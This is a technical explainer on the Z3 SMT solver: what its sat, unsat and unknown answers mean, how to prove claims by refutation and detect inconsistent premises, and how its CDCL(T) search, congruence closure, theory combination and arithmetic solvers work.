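# The Z3 SMT solver: what it can decide, where it fails, and how it is used to check software and the output of language models

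## What Z3 is and what its answers mean

Z3 is a computer program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. The formula may be about numbers, bits, arrays, strings or functions. Z3 searches for values that make it true and returns one of three answers: such values exist, no such values exist, or Z3 could not determine whether they exist. Programs of this kind are called SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. Z3 comes from Microsoft Research, and its home page, *Z3*, lists program verification, compiler validation, testing and network verification among its uses. In most of these uses, another program writes the formula and reads the answer, so people can depend on Z3 without seeing it.

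### From true/false variables to theories

The simplest formulas contain only variables that are true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Whether some choice of truth values makes such a formula true is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. The University of Maryland's *Solving SAT and SMT Problems Using Z3*, a set of course notes, starts with this formula:

(a or not b) and (not a or c)

Three variables allow 2³ = 8 combinations, few enough to try by hand. With all three false, "not b" makes the left bracket true and "not a" makes the right one true, so the formula is satisfiable. Z3 returns this same satisfying assignment. The notes then add the condition that a, b and c are not all false. Z3 now returns b false and c true, and gives no value for a because either works. A last condition, that a is false and b is true, makes the left bracket false whatever c is, so Z3 returns "unsat".

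Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, and 300 variables allow more than 10⁹⁰. A practical solver therefore has to rule out many combinations at once. Z3 does this by learning a new constraint from each dead end.

Plain SAT has no arithmetic, so a SAT solver treats "x + y < 0" as a single true-or-false variable with no connection to "x > 0". A theory supplies the connection by fixing the meaning of a set of symbols, such as + for addition and < for "less than". *The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026), which defines the common input language of SMT solvers, states the SMT problem as whether there is an interpretation that respects the theory and makes the formula true. The solver may give x any value, but + must still mean addition.

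A formula from Bjørner, Eisenhofer and colleagues, in *Z3 Internals (Draft)*, is small enough to solve by hand:

(x > 0 or y > 0) and x + y < 0

The formula (x > 0 or y > 0) and x + y < 0 has the true/false skeleton (p or q) and r, where p stands for "x > 0", q for "y > 0" and r for "x + y < 0". The skeleton has three solutions, in which r is true along with p, q or both. Arithmetic rules out the one where p and q are both true, since two positive numbers cannot have a negative sum. The solution with p false and q true requires x ≤ 0, y > 0 and x + y < 0. The values x = −2 and y = 1 meet these conditions, so the formula is satisfiable. If a user adds the conditions x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, the formula becomes unsatisfiable because the sum can no longer be negative, although the skeleton (p or q) and r still has the same three solutions.

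These formulas have no quantifiers, which are the phrases "for all" and "there exists". Quantifiers make the problem harder because checking even one proposed value can require checking infinitely many cases. For example, to satisfy the formula "for all integers y, x ≤ y", x must be less than or equal to every integer. No value of x works because there is no smallest integer.

A fragment is a class of formulas defined by the theories and quantifiers they may use. It is decidable if some procedure stops with the right answer for every formula in it. Plain SAT is decidable because a procedure can try every combination of truth values, however long that takes. Barrett and colleagues give arrays as an example of a theory that is only partly decidable: array formulas without quantifiers are decidable, but the full language with quantifiers is not. Formulas over the real numbers with addition and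 multiplication are decidable even with quantifiers. For integers, according to the Maryland notes, multiplying variables by one another is enough to make the problem undecidable.

A procedure is sound if it never returns a wrong "sat" or a wrong "unsat", and complete if it always reaches one of those two answers. The properties are independent, and soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that printed "unknown" for every input would be sound.

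### Sat, unsat and unknown

In the SMT-LIB language, a user adds formulas with the command `assert` and starts the search with `check-sat`. The answer "sat" means that the solver has found a satisfying assignment. Logicians call this assignment a model, so the command that prints it is `get-model`. If the formulas have no quantifiers, a user can easily check the answer by substituting the values and calculating. The answer "unsat" means that no satisfying assignment exists, so there are no values to substitute. A solver can print a proof on request, but the SMT-LIB standard by Barrett and colleagues leaves the proof's format to each solver.

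"Unknown" means that the search was inconclusive. The standard mentions resource limits and the solver's incompleteness as possible reasons. After "unknown", a solver may still print values in response to `get-model`, but the standard requires those values to satisfy the formula only if the answer was "sat". A program that uses Z3 and reads the values without checking the answer can therefore mistake values that don't satisfy the formula for a solution.

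### How a search for values proves a claim

A claim follows from premises when every assignment that makes the premises true also makes the claim true. Equivalently, no assignment makes the premises true and the claim false. *Logical reasoning and programming*, a university lecture by Chvalovský (2025), gives this equivalence as part of the definition of logical consequence. Nobody can check every assignment when the variables range over all the integers, but the second form is a satisfiability question, which a solver can attempt. The user asserts the premises and the negation of the claim, then runs `check-sat`. If the answer is "unsat", the claim follows. When there are no premises, "unsat" means the claim is valid, or true under every assignment.

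The Maryland notes prove in this way that y > 0 implies x + y > x for all integers x and y. The negation is "y > 0 and x + y ≤ x". Subtracting x from both sides of the second part leaves y ≤ 0, which contradicts y > 0, and Z3 reports that there is no solution among the infinitely many pairs of integers.

With the weaker condition y ≥ 0, the negation becomes "y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0", which y = 0 satisfies with any x. Z3 returns "sat", and the satisfying assignment is a counterexample to the claim. The counterexample is often more useful for debugging than the verdict alone, because it is a concrete case in which the program goes wrong.

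The choice of theory matters as much as the wording of the claim. On a computer that stores whole numbers from 0 to 65,535 in 16 bits, adding 1 to 65,535 gives 0. The theory of bit-vectors describes this kind of arithmetic. Under that theory, the original claim with y > 0 is false, and x = 65,535, y = 1 is a counterexample. Both verdicts are correct, but only the bit-vector verdict applies to the machine.

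If Z3 returns "unknown", it has not determined whether the formula is satisfiable. This result does not support the claim that no counterexample exists, because the search may have stopped long before reaching one. The instructions for AI agents in Z3's source repository (2026) recommend trying again with a simpler formula or more time, and note that the proof may need auxiliary lemmas or induction.

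"Sat" on the negated claim shows that the claim does not follow from the premises, but not whether the premises rule it out or leave it open. Suppose the only premise is x > 3. Neither "x < 2" nor "x > 10" follows, since x = 5 is a counterexample to both. But the premise rules out "x < 2", while "x > 10" may or may not hold. The same difference exists between a rulebook that forbids something and one that never mentions it.

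The user tells the cases apart by running a second query with the premises and the claim itself. "x > 3 and x < 2" is unsat, so the premise contradicts the claim. "x > 3 and x > 10" is sat, for example with x = 11, so the premise leaves the claim open. The two queries have four possible pairs of definite answers.

| Premises with the negated claim | Premises with the claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
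| unsat | sat | The claim follows |
| sat | unsat | The premises contradict the claim |
| sat | sat | The premises leave the claim open |
| unsat | unsat | The premises are inconsistent |

If one query returns "unknown", the other's answer still holds. If Z3 returns "unsat" for the negated claim and "unknown" for the claim itself, the claim follows from the premises, though the premises might be inconsistent. If Z3 returns "sat" for the negated claim and "unknown" for the claim, the claim does not follow, and the premises may or may not contradict it.

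The bottom row of the table, where the premises are inconsistent, is the dangerous one. No assignment makes inconsistent premises true together, so none can satisfy them along with the negation of a claim, and the refutation test returns "unsat" for every claim. For example, the premises "x > 3" and "x < 2" imply both that x is 7 and that x is not 7. A user who runs only the refutation test sees a proof every time and has no sign that the premises are inconsistent.

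The remedy is to run `check-sat` on the premises before adding any claim. "Sat" means that the premises are consistent, and the check doesn't need repeating for later claims. Testing both a claim and its negation against the premises also reveals an inconsistency, because both queries then return "unsat". If the premises were consistent, any assignment that satisfied them would make the claim either true or false, so at least one query would be satisfiable.

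### A worked example

One of the example programs for Z3, written in Python by Microsoft, uses the classic syllogism: all humans are mortal, Socrates is a human, therefore Socrates is mortal. The SMT-LIB version below adds a second name, Zeus, whom the premises don't mention. The comment after each semicolon shows Z3's reply. As Microsoft's *Basic Commands* explains, `push` and `pop` open and close a scope. Here they remove each claim before the next one is added, but keep the premises.

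```
(declare-sort Object 0)
(declare-fun Human (Object) Bool)
(declare-fun Mortal (Object) Bool)
(declare-const socrates Object)
(declare-const zeus Object)

(assert (forall ((x Object)) (=> (Human x) (Mortal x))))
(assert (Human socrates))
(check-sat)                        ; sat

(push 1)
(assert (not (Mortal socrates)))
(check-sat)                        ; unsat
(pop 1)

(push 1)
(assert (Mortal socrates))
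(check-sat)                        ; sat
(pop 1)

(push 1)
(assert (not (Mortal zeus)))
(check-sat)                        ; sat
(pop 1)

(push 1)
(assert (Mortal zeus))
(check-sat)                        ; sat
(pop 1)
```

The opening lines declare a kind of thing, two properties that a thing may have, and two names. None of these symbols has a fixed meaning, so Z3 may interpret "Human" and "Mortal" in any way that fits the premises. The `=>` sign means "implies". The first `check-sat` returns "sat", so the premises are consistent. Adding "Socrates is not mortal" to the premises gives "unsat", and adding "Socrates is mortal" instead gives "sat". By the table, it follows from the premises that Socrates is mortal.

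For Zeus both queries give "sat", so the premises don't determine whether he is mortal. The counterexample to "Zeus is mortal" is a world with two objects, where Socrates is human and mortal and Zeus is neither. In the query that asserts "Zeus is mortal", Z3 can let both names stand for a single object, because no premise states that Socrates and Zeus are different. Most readers would assume they are, but a solver uses only what the formula contains, so a user who needs them to be distinct has to assert it.

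Suppose that someone now extends the premises with two entries, one of them a mistake:

```
(assert (Human zeus))
(assert (not (Mortal zeus)))
(check-sat)                        ; unsat
```

No assignment satisfies the three premises "all humans are mortal", "Zeus is human" and "Zeus is not mortal" together. With all three present, the refutation test "proves" both that Socrates is mortal and that he is not, even though neither premise about Zeus mentions him. If the user has labelled the premises and turned on the relevant option, the command `get-unsat-core` prints the labels of a set of premises that contradict each other. Here a useful result would list the general rule and the two premises about Zeus. The SMT-LIB standard does not require the set to be as small as possible, so it may include premises that aren't needed for the contradiction.

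### Origin and releases

De Moura and Bjørner began work on Z3 in 2006. In Microsoft Research's *The inner magic behind the Z3 theorem prover* (2019), they recall two uses that shaped its design. One was program verification, which is proving that code meets its specification. The other was dynamic symbolic execution, a testing method in which a tool runs a program, records as formulas the conditions that determine its path, and has a solver compute inputs that make it take other paths. They presented Z3 in a 2008 conference paper.

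Accounts differ on when Z3 became open source because Microsoft released the source code under two different licences. The first, in October 2012, excluded commercial use. De Moura (2012) announced this release as open source in *Releasing the Z3 source code*, explaining that some algorithms in the team's papers were hard to reproduce and that the code would let others dispute the papers' claims. Microsoft adopted the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, in March 2015, according to Microsoft Research's *Z3 wins 2015 ACM SIGPLAN Award* (2015).

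Z3 version 5.0.0 came out on 17 July 2026. The Z3 Theorem Prover Project's package list includes seven later releases, most recently 5.4.1 on 11 November 2026.

Version numbers matter to anyone reading a Z3 result, because the same formula can get a different answer from a different version. The *Release Notes* for Z3 5.0.0 list a new theory of finite sets and several fixes for unsound behaviour. One fix corrects the string solver, which had skipped a constraint because of a guess that the search could later withdraw. Another stops Z3 from eliminating variables under quantifiers in a way that could change the answer. The release also makes one of Z3's procedures return "sat" for some formulas on which it used to return "unknown".

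A measurement of how many formulas Z3 solves, or how often it errs, applies to the version the researchers ran, so a report of a result from an older version has to name that version. Some projects depend on particular releases. One is F\*, a programming language with a verifier that relies on Z3. In *doc*, a 2025 change to the release notes of a software distribution, van Dijk wrote that F\* still needed specific versions of Z3 after the distribution had moved its default Z3 version from 4.8 to 4.15.

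## How Z3 searches for an answer

A person can test all three skeleton solutions of (x > 0 or y > 0) and x + y < 0 against arithmetic. But formulas from program checkers can contain thousands of comparisons, and their skeletons have too many solutions to list. So Z3's default engine builds one combination of truth values at a time and tests it against the theories as it grows. When a combination fails, Z3 finds the part that caused the failure and adds a constraint that excludes every combination containing that part.

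This design is called CDCL(T). CDCL stands for conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind modern SAT solvers, and T stands for the theories. A SAT solver assigns the truth values, and theory solvers check them, each handling one theory such as arithmetic or arrays. CDCL(T) grew out of DPLL(T), which is built around a SAT procedure invented by Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland.

### Turning a formula into clauses

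An atom is a statement with no "and", "or" or "not" in it, such as x > 0. A literal is an atom or its negation, and a clause is one or more literals joined by "or". The SAT solver works on a list of clauses, all of which must be true. The example formula already has this form, with the clauses "x > 0 or y > 0" and "x + y < 0".

Most formulas need converting first, and multiplying out the brackets can make them enormous. The formula "(a₁ and b₁) or (a₂ and b₂) or … or (aₙ and bₙ)" turns into 2ⁿ clauses, one for each way of picking a letter from every bracket. Z3 uses the Tseitin transformation, which gives each bracket a new true/false variable. For "a and b" it adds a variable t and three clauses:

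- not t or a
- not t or b
- not a or not b or t

These clauses make t true exactly when a and b are both true, so t can replace the bracket everywhere. With 30 brackets, the transformation produces 91 clauses, whereas multiplying out would produce more than a billion.

### Decisions, propagation and conflicts

Z3 keeps the truth values it has assigned so far in an ordered list, the trail. The search repeats these steps:

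1. **Propagation.** If every literal in a clause except one is false, the remaining literal must be true. Z3 adds it to the trail and records the clause as the reason.
2. **Theory check.** The theory solvers examine the trail. A solver may find a contradiction, derive the value of another literal, or ask for a case split.
3. **Decision.** If nothing more follows, Z3 picks an atom without a value and guesses one.
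4. **Conflict.** If a clause becomes false or a theory solver finds a contradiction, Z3 derives a new clause from the conflict, takes back assignments from the end of the trail, and continues.

Z3 returns "sat" when the trail makes every clause true and the theory solvers can find values to match. It returns "unsat" when it finds a conflict that does not depend on any guess.

Bjørner and colleagues trace three possible runs of this search on the example formula. Each starts with propagation, in which Z3 sets "x + y < 0" to true because it is the only literal in its clause. If Z3 then guesses that x > 0 is false, the clause "x > 0 or y > 0" forces y > 0 to be true. The arithmetic solver finds values such as x = −2 and y = 1, and the search ends with "sat" after a single guess.

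Suppose instead that Z3 guesses that x > 0 is true and then that y > 0 is true. Both clauses are now true, but the arithmetic solver finds that the two guesses contradict x + y < 0. It returns a conflict clause, made of the negations of the literals that clash:

not (x > 0) or not (y > 0) or not (x + y < 0)

The formula requires x + y < 0, so the last literal can never be true, and Z3 drops it. It takes back the guess y > 0 and keeps x > 0. The shortened clause, "not (x > 0) or not (y > 0)", now forces y > 0 to be false, and values such as x = 1 and y = −2 satisfy the formula.

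The search can also avoid this conflict. After Z3 guesses x > 0, the arithmetic solver can combine that guess with x + y < 0 to derive that y > 0 is false, before the SAT solver guesses a value for y > 0. This step is called theory propagation. Looking for such consequences takes time, but each one the solver finds saves a wrong guess and the work of undoing it.

A learned clause excludes many combinations besides the one that caused the conflict. In a formula with 300 atoms, a clause of two literals excludes a quarter of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Z3 often makes the clause stronger by tracing the conflict back to its cause. Suppose the formula also contains the clauses "not d or x > 0" and "not d or y > 0", and Z3 guesses that d is true. Propagation makes x > 0 and y > 0 true, and the arithmetic solver returns "not (x > 0) or not (y > 0)". Z3 combines this clause with "not d or y > 0". The literals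 "y > 0" and "not (y > 0)" cancel, leaving "not (x > 0) or not d". Combining that result with "not d or x > 0" leaves "not d".

Cancelling opposite literals in this way is called resolution. Here it shows that d is false in every solution. As Z3 moves back along the trail, it drops assignments that do not appear in the learned clause, without trying their opposite values.

Z3 also uses resolution to reach "unsat". If a user adds the conditions x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 to the original formula, the arithmetic solver finds that they contradict x + y < 0 and returns a clause with the negations of all three. Each of the three is also a clause by itself, so resolving them with the returned clause removes every literal. The remaining empty clause cannot be true, and Z3 has no guess to undo, so it reports "unsat".

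These answers are sound only if every clause and every propagation from a theory solver follows from the formula and the theory. A clause that doesn't follow could exclude a solution and produce a wrong "unsat". Leaving out a needed clause can produce a wrong "sat". Z3 5.0.0 fixed a string-solver bug of this second kind, in which the solver skipped a clause because of a guess and the clause was still missing after Z3 withdrew the guess. The solver could then fail to derive, for example, that a search for one string inside another must return −1 when the second string does not contain the first. The corrected version skips the clause only if one of its literals is true independently of any guess.

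### When the theory solvers run

Running every theory solver in full after each assignment would be slow. Z3 sends a solver only the atoms that concern its theory, and solvers can postpone time-consuming work until the SAT solver has tried the existing case splits. For example, an arithmetic solver can first work with fractions and look for whole-number values later.

Z3 can also hide irrelevant atoms from its theory solvers. If a clause "A or B" is true because A is true, they may not need to examine B. Bjørner and colleagues call this relevancy filtering. It matters most for arrays and quantifiers, where each extra atom can cause Z3 to add constraints and enlarge the search.

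Theory solvers must also be able to remove constraints quickly when the search backtracks. Dutertre and de Moura designed an arithmetic solver for this purpose in 2006, and Z3's solver for linear arithmetic follows their design. It gives a sum such as x + y a name, s, and keeps the equation s = x + y throughout the search. The atom x + y < 0 then becomes s < 0, an upper bound on one variable, so assigning or withdrawing an atom changes only a bound.

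### Equality and congruence closure

The equality solver stands between the SAT solver and the other theory solvers, because every theory uses the symbol "=". It also handles uninterpreted functions, whose only fixed property is that equal inputs give equal outputs. Logicians call this property congruence. The following three conditions, another example from Bjørner and colleagues, are unsatisfiable because of it:

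a = f(f(a)), a = f(f(f(a))), a ≠ f(a)

Applying f to both sides of a = f(f(a)) gives f(a) = f(f(f(a))). Since a = f(f(f(a))), it follows that f(a) = a, which contradicts a ≠ f(a).

Z3 reaches the contradiction by sorting terms into classes of equal terms, a procedure called congruence closure. It first writes n₁ for f(a), n₂ for f(n₁) and n₃ for f(n₂). The equations then become a = n₂ and a = n₃, so Z3 groups the terms into the classes {a, n₂, n₃} and {n₁}. Next, it looks for applications of the same function to equal arguments. Since n₁ is f(a), n₃ is f(n₂), and a and n₂ are in the same class, n₁ and n₃ must be equal, and their classes merge into {a, n₁, n₂, n₃}. This class contains both a and n₁, but the formula requires a ≠ n₁.

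Z3 finds congruent terms quickly by keeping a table indexed by the function and the classes of its arguments, since two terms with the same index are congruent. When two classes merge, Z3 relabels the smaller one and updates only the table entries for terms that have a member of that class as an argument. It logs all changes so that it can undo them when it backtracks. *Fast decision procedures based on congruence closure* (Nelson and Oppen, 1980) is an early treatment of such procedures.

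Z3 also records why it merged each pair of terms, because it needs the reasons to build a conflict clause. In the example, the clause is "a ≠ f(f(a)) or a ≠ f(f(f(a))) or a = f(a)". If a new equation connects two terms already in the same class, Z3 discards the equation's reason. It may therefore miss a shorter explanation of a later conflict and learn a weaker clause. According to Bjørner and colleagues, solvers generally accept this because a search with many conflicts can still produce strong enough clauses.

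### How separate theory solvers cooperate

Many formulas mix theories. Course slides by Stanford University (2019) give this example, where "write(B, i, v)" is the array B with the value v stored at position i, and "read" looks up a position:

a = b + 2 and A = write(B, a + 1, 4) and (read(A, b + 3) = 2 or f(a − 1) ≠ f(b + 1))

From a = b + 2, the arithmetic solver can derive a + 1 = b + 3 and a − 1 = b + 1. The array solver uses a + 1 = b + 3 to conclude that read(A, b + 3) is 4, which rules out the value 2. The equality solver uses a − 1 = b + 1 to conclude that f(a − 1) = f(b + 1). Both alternatives in the last bracket are therefore false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The solvers shared only equalities, so none had to interpret another solver's symbols.

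Nelson and Oppen turned this observation into a general method in *Simplification by Cooperating Decision Procedures* (1979). They used it in a program that simplified expressions with integers, lists, arrays and uninterpreted functions. Nelson later used the method in Simplify, a prover for checking programs, which he described with Detlefs and Saxe in 2005.

The method first separates the theories. It replaces a mixed term such as f(a − 1) with f(u) and adds the equation u = a − 1, so that each solver receives only symbols of its own theory. Z3 gets the same effect without creating the extra variables. The solvers then exchange equalities between the variables they share. If every solver can satisfy its own part under the same choice of which shared variables are equal and which are different, the whole formula is satisfiable.

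This conclusion is safe under two conditions. The first is that the theories share no symbol except "=". Otherwise one solver might have the constraint x < y and another y < x. Each constraint is consistent with x and y being different, so neither solver would detect the contradiction.

The theories must also be stably infinite, which means that any quantifier-free formula satisfiable in the theory is also satisfiable in an infinite domain. Suppose one theory allows only two values, and the equality solver has the constraints that x, f(x) and f(f(x)) are all different. If x is the only shared variable, the solvers have no equality to exchange, and each finds its own part satisfiable, even though three different values cannot fit into a domain of two. Bit-vectors have a finite domain, so Z3 treats them differently. By the end of a search, every bit of every bit-vector term has a value, and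 the equalities between terms are available to all the solvers.

The solvers still have to find the right equalities. For some theories, such as linear arithmetic over fractions, each solver only has to pass on the equalities that its constraints imply. *Model-based Theory Combination* (de Moura and Bjørner, 2008) shows why linear arithmetic over the integers is harder, using the example of three integers between 0 and 1. At least two of them must be equal, but the constraints do not imply that any particular pair is. Theories in which this cannot happen are called convex. For a theory that isn't convex, a solver may have to try different ways of sorting the variables into groups of equal ones, and ten variables allow 115,975 groupings.

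An earlier approach, delayed theory combination, creates an equality atom for every pair of shared variables and lets the SAT solver guess whether each atom is true. With 100 shared variables, this adds 4,950 atoms to the search, most of them irrelevant.

### Guessing equalities from current values

Z3's method, model-based theory combination, creates far fewer of these atoms. ("Model" here means a satisfying assignment.) The arithmetic solver already has a current value for each of its variables. If two shared variables have the same value, Z3 guesses that they are equal and passes the equality to the other solvers. If the guess leads to a conflict, Z3 backtracks as it would from any other decision. Finding variables with the same value takes little computation, whereas proving that two variables are equal in every solution can take a lot.

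Bjørner and colleagues illustrate the method with integers x and y:

x = f(y − 1), f(x) ≠ f(y), 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1

Here z stands for y − 1. The equality solver handles x = f(z) and f(x) ≠ f(y), while the arithmetic solver handles the bounds and z = y − 1. If the arithmetic solver starts with x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, then x and y have the same value, so Z3 guesses that x = y. Congruence then gives f(x) = f(y), which contradicts f(x) ≠ f(y), so Z3 concludes that x ≠ y.

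The arithmetic solver now has to change its values, and finds x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0. This time x and z have the same value, so Z3 guesses x = z. The constraint x = f(z) then means that f(0) = 0, and f(x) ≠ f(y) means that f(1) cannot be 0. The equality solver finds no contradiction, and Z3 returns "sat". One satisfying assignment is x = 0, y = 1, f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1.

Many equalities between current values are coincidental. The arithmetic solver can reduce their number by moving variables to different values within their bounds before Z3 makes any guesses. It also passes on some implied equalities that take almost no computation to find, such as the equality of two variables whose bounds fix them both at 5.

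De Moura and Bjørner tested the method on 1,604 formulas, allowing ten minutes for each. Z3 solved all of them in a total of 127 seconds. A version of Z3 that used delayed theory combination failed on 339, and the solvers MathSAT and Yices failed on 95 and 155. Z3 guessed an average of only 2.46 shared equalities, with a maximum of 57.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward Z3 because its developers ran the tests, their version of delayed combination lacked several optimizations, and they wrote one of the seven families of formulas to expose a weakness in that approach. The low number of guesses is better evidence for the method, because it directly supports the idea that few equalities between theories matter in practice.

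### Why a simple formula can take exponential time

Even with only equality to deal with, the search can be hopelessly slow. Bjørner and colleagues give an example with a chain of variables from a₀ to a₁₀₀. For each i from 0 to 99, the formula contains three conditions:

- aᵢ = bᵢ or aᵢ = cᵢ
- if aᵢ = bᵢ, then bᵢ = aᵢ₊₁
- if aᵢ = cᵢ, then cᵢ = aᵢ₊₁

It also requires a₀ ≠ a₁₀₀. A person can quickly see the contradiction. Whether aᵢ equals bᵢ or cᵢ, it also equals aᵢ₊₁, so a₀ must equal a₁₀₀.

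The basic CDCL(T) search cannot use this argument because it builds learned clauses only from atoms in the original formula, and aᵢ = aᵢ₊₁ is not one of them. Suppose Z3 tries the route that passes through b at every link. It finds a contradiction and learns a clause that excludes this route. The clause mentions every b along the route, so it does not exclude a route that passes through c at a single link. Each link doubles the number of routes to exclude, so a chain of 100 links has 2¹⁰⁰. The shortest proof by resolution over the original atoms therefore has about 2¹⁰⁰ clauses, which would take some 40 trillion years to learn at a billion clauses a second.

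Adding the missing atoms removes the difficulty. Two lemmas for each link are enough:

- if aᵢ = bᵢ and bᵢ = aᵢ₊₁, then aᵢ = aᵢ₊₁
- if aᵢ = cᵢ and cᵢ = aᵢ₊₁, then aᵢ = aᵢ₊₁

Z3 can now prove aᵢ = aᵢ₊₁ once for each link, without considering the rest of the chain. The proof needs 200 lemmas, and its length grows linearly with the number of links.

Z3 adds lemmas of this kind during the search. It counts how often each step of equality reasoning occurs in conflicts and adds the step as a clause when the count passes a threshold. This technique, dynamic Ackermann reduction, also covers congruence steps such as "if s = t, then f(s) = f(t)".

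De Moura and Bjørner measured its effect on a related family of formulas. Each formula has N pairs of variables, xᵢ and yᵢ. For each pair, a true/false variable sets both members to v₀ or both to v₁, so they are always equal. But the formula states that a nested term such as f(x₃, f(x₂, x₁)) differs from the same term built from the y's. With a limit of ten minutes per formula, Z3 failed on 77 of the 99 formulas without the extra lemmas. With them, it solved all 99 in under two seconds in total.

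The lemmas add new atoms, and each one enlarges the search. Bjørner and colleagues warn that the lemmas can slow Z3 down on formulas that are mostly satisfiable, and users can turn them off. They also do not cover every theory. If the chain uses ≤ instead of = and requires a₀ > a₁₀₀, the basic search again has no short proof. Lemmas for ≤ would shorten the proof, but Z3 counts repeated steps only for equality and bit-vectors.

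### Other engines

Z3 passes some classes of formulas to separate engines instead of the main loop. NLSAT handles polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, and the main loop also calls it after faster methods have failed. SPACER handles constrained Horn clauses, which are rules that can describe programs with loops. QSAT handles formulas with quantifiers in certain theories.

Bjørner and Nachmanson describe two versions of the main loop in *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers*. The older version supports all the theories. The newer one uses more recent SAT techniques, and Z3 has used it mainly for bit-vectors and for constraints that count true/false variables. The developers have been extending the newer version to replace the older one, but in October 2025 Z3's release notes still listed a core of this kind as a planned feature.

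Users can also run the search on several processor threads. Since version 4.15.4, the threads have worked on different parts of a shared search tree. Since version 5.0.0, they have also exchanged backbone literals, which have the same truth value in every solution, so those that one thread finds shorten the search in the others.

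## Which formulas without quantifiers Z3 can decide

Deciding a formula can take too long even when its theory is decidable. For example, trying every combination of truth values decides SAT, but this becomes too slow as the number of variables grows. A user therefore needs to know whether a theory is decidable and how long Z3 is likely to take.

Complexity theory describes how the time needed for the hardest formulas grows with their length. Polynomial growth, such as the square of the length, is usually manageable, while exponential growth is not. Problems in the class NP have solutions that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for one would lead to polynomial-time methods for all the others. SAT is NP-complete, and deciding the formulas of any theory is at least as hard as SAT once they may contain "or".

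Comparisons between theories therefore use conjunctions, which are atoms and negated atoms joined by "and". A theory solver receives such a conjunction from the trail. *Internals of Arithmetic Reasoning in Z3* (Bjørner and Nachmanson, 2025) ranks the arithmetic theories by how hard their conjunctions are to decide. Conjunctions of linear constraints over the reals can be decided in polynomial time, and conjunctions of polynomial constraints over the integers are undecidable.

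### Equality and uninterpreted functions

Formulas in the theory of equality with uninterpreted functions are built from equalities and disequalities between terms such as a and f(f(a)). Congruence closure decides any conjunction of these in polynomial time. If it merges all the terms that must be equal and finds no contradiction, Z3 can give each class of equal terms its own value.

Because this theory is fast, users often substitute it for a harder one. To prove that a = b implies a·c = b·c, a user can replace multiplication with an arbitrary function f. The conditions a = b and f(a, c) ≠ f(b, c) are unsatisfiable by congruence alone. This "unsat" result holds for every function f, including multiplication. A "sat" result would not necessarily carry over, because f does not have to satisfy facts such as 2·3 = 6.

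Functions can also make a formula much smaller. Bjørner and Nachmanson describe a factory-planning problem with about 10,000 tasks, 1,000 stations and 10 operators per station. Using a true/false variable for every combination of task, station and operator would require 100 million of them. With the functions station(i) and operator(i), the formula needs only a few terms per task, although Z3 then derives fewer consequences from each guess.

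### Linear arithmetic over the reals

Linear arithmetic allows addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. For example, the constraints 0 < x < y < z and x + y + z = 1 have the solution x = 1/6, y = 1/3, z = 1/2 over the reals.

Z3 uses a version of the simplex method, which works on the equations that define the named sums and on the bounds that the search sets. Bjørner and colleagues work through this formula:

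x ≥ 0 and (x + y ≤ 2 or x + 2y ≥ 6) and (x + y ≥ 2 or x + 2y > 4)

With s₁ for x + y and s₂ for x + 2y, suppose the SAT solver chooses s₁ ≤ 2 and s₁ ≥ 2. All variables start at 0, so s₁ is too small. Z3 cannot change s₁ directly, because its value depends on x and y. It therefore solves the first equation for y and substitutes the result into the second:

y = s₁ − x and s₂ = 2s₁ − x

This exchange of roles between s₁ and y is called a pivot. Z3 can now set s₁ to 2. With x still at 0, the equations give y = 2 and s₂ = 4, and every bound holds.

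Z3 finds a conflict when a variable is outside its bounds and no other variable in its equation can change in the direction that would bring it back. For example, Z3 detects that x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 contradict x + y < 0 because, when x and y are both at their lower bounds, neither can decrease to bring the sum below 0.

With a suitable rule for choosing pivots, simplex always stops. It can take exponentially many steps on specially built inputs, but such inputs are rare in practice. Other methods guarantee polynomial time.

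More often, large numbers slow Z3 down. Z3 calculates with exact fractions, which prevents rounding errors from producing a wrong answer, but repeated pivots can make the numerators and denominators very long. Bjørner and Nachmanson call the exact arithmetic a "show-stopper" for applications dominated by linear programming, such as traffic engineering. The developers also built a version with floating-point numbers, but found it impractical to combine with efficient backtracking.

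### Linear arithmetic over the integers

If all variables are integers, 0 < x < y < z and x + y + z = 1 is unsatisfiable, because the sum is at least 1 + 2 + 3. Deciding whether a conjunction of linear constraints over the integers is satisfiable is NP-complete. The problem is decidable because every satisfiable conjunction has a solution within a bound that a program can calculate from the formula. Searching all the way to that bound would take far too long, so Z3 combines several faster tests.

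It first runs simplex as if the variables were real. If no real values satisfy the constraints, no integers do. Otherwise Z3 looks for an integer solution near the one it has, or for a reason why none exists. Bjørner and Nachmanson use these constraints as an example:

3x + y ≤ 9 and −3y ≤ −2

The second constraint means y ≥ 2/3, so simplex may return x = 0 and y = 2/3.

**Cube test.** Bromberger and Weidenbach devised a test that looks for a real solution with enough room around it to round safely. Rounding to the nearest integer changes each variable by at most 1/2, so it changes 3x + y by at most (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and −3y by at most 3/2. The test subtracts these margins from the right-hand sides:

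3x + y ≤ 7 and −3y ≤ −3.5

One real solution is x = 35/18 and y = 7/6. Rounding gives x = 2 and y = 1, which satisfy the original constraints. If the stricter constraints have no solution, the test is inconclusive. For example, the stricter version of 1 ≤ 3x ≤ 3 requires 3x to be at least 2.5 and at most 1.5, which is impossible, but x = 1 satisfies the original.

In the cube test, Z3 can leave out the margin for constraints such as x − y ≤ 6, because rounding x and y to the nearest integers keeps the constraint true, provided that both round halves in the same direction. This lets the test succeed more often. According to Bjørner and Nachmanson, the cube test was a deciding factor in making the newer arithmetic solver faster than its predecessor.

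If simplex returns y = 2/3 for an integer variable y, Z3 can branch by splitting the search into y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 1. The case y ≤ 0 contradicts y ≥ 2/3, while y ≥ 1 allows x = 0 and y = 1. Branching alone may never stop. For example, 3x − 3y = 1 has real solutions but no integer ones, and if x and y are unbounded, each split leaves other fractional solutions to try.

A cut is a new constraint that removes fractional solutions but keeps all the integer ones. Since y ≥ 2/3 and y is an integer, y ≥ 1. Then 3x ≤ 8, so x ≤ 8/3, and x ≤ 2 because x is also an integer. Z3 also uses more general cuts that combine several constraints.

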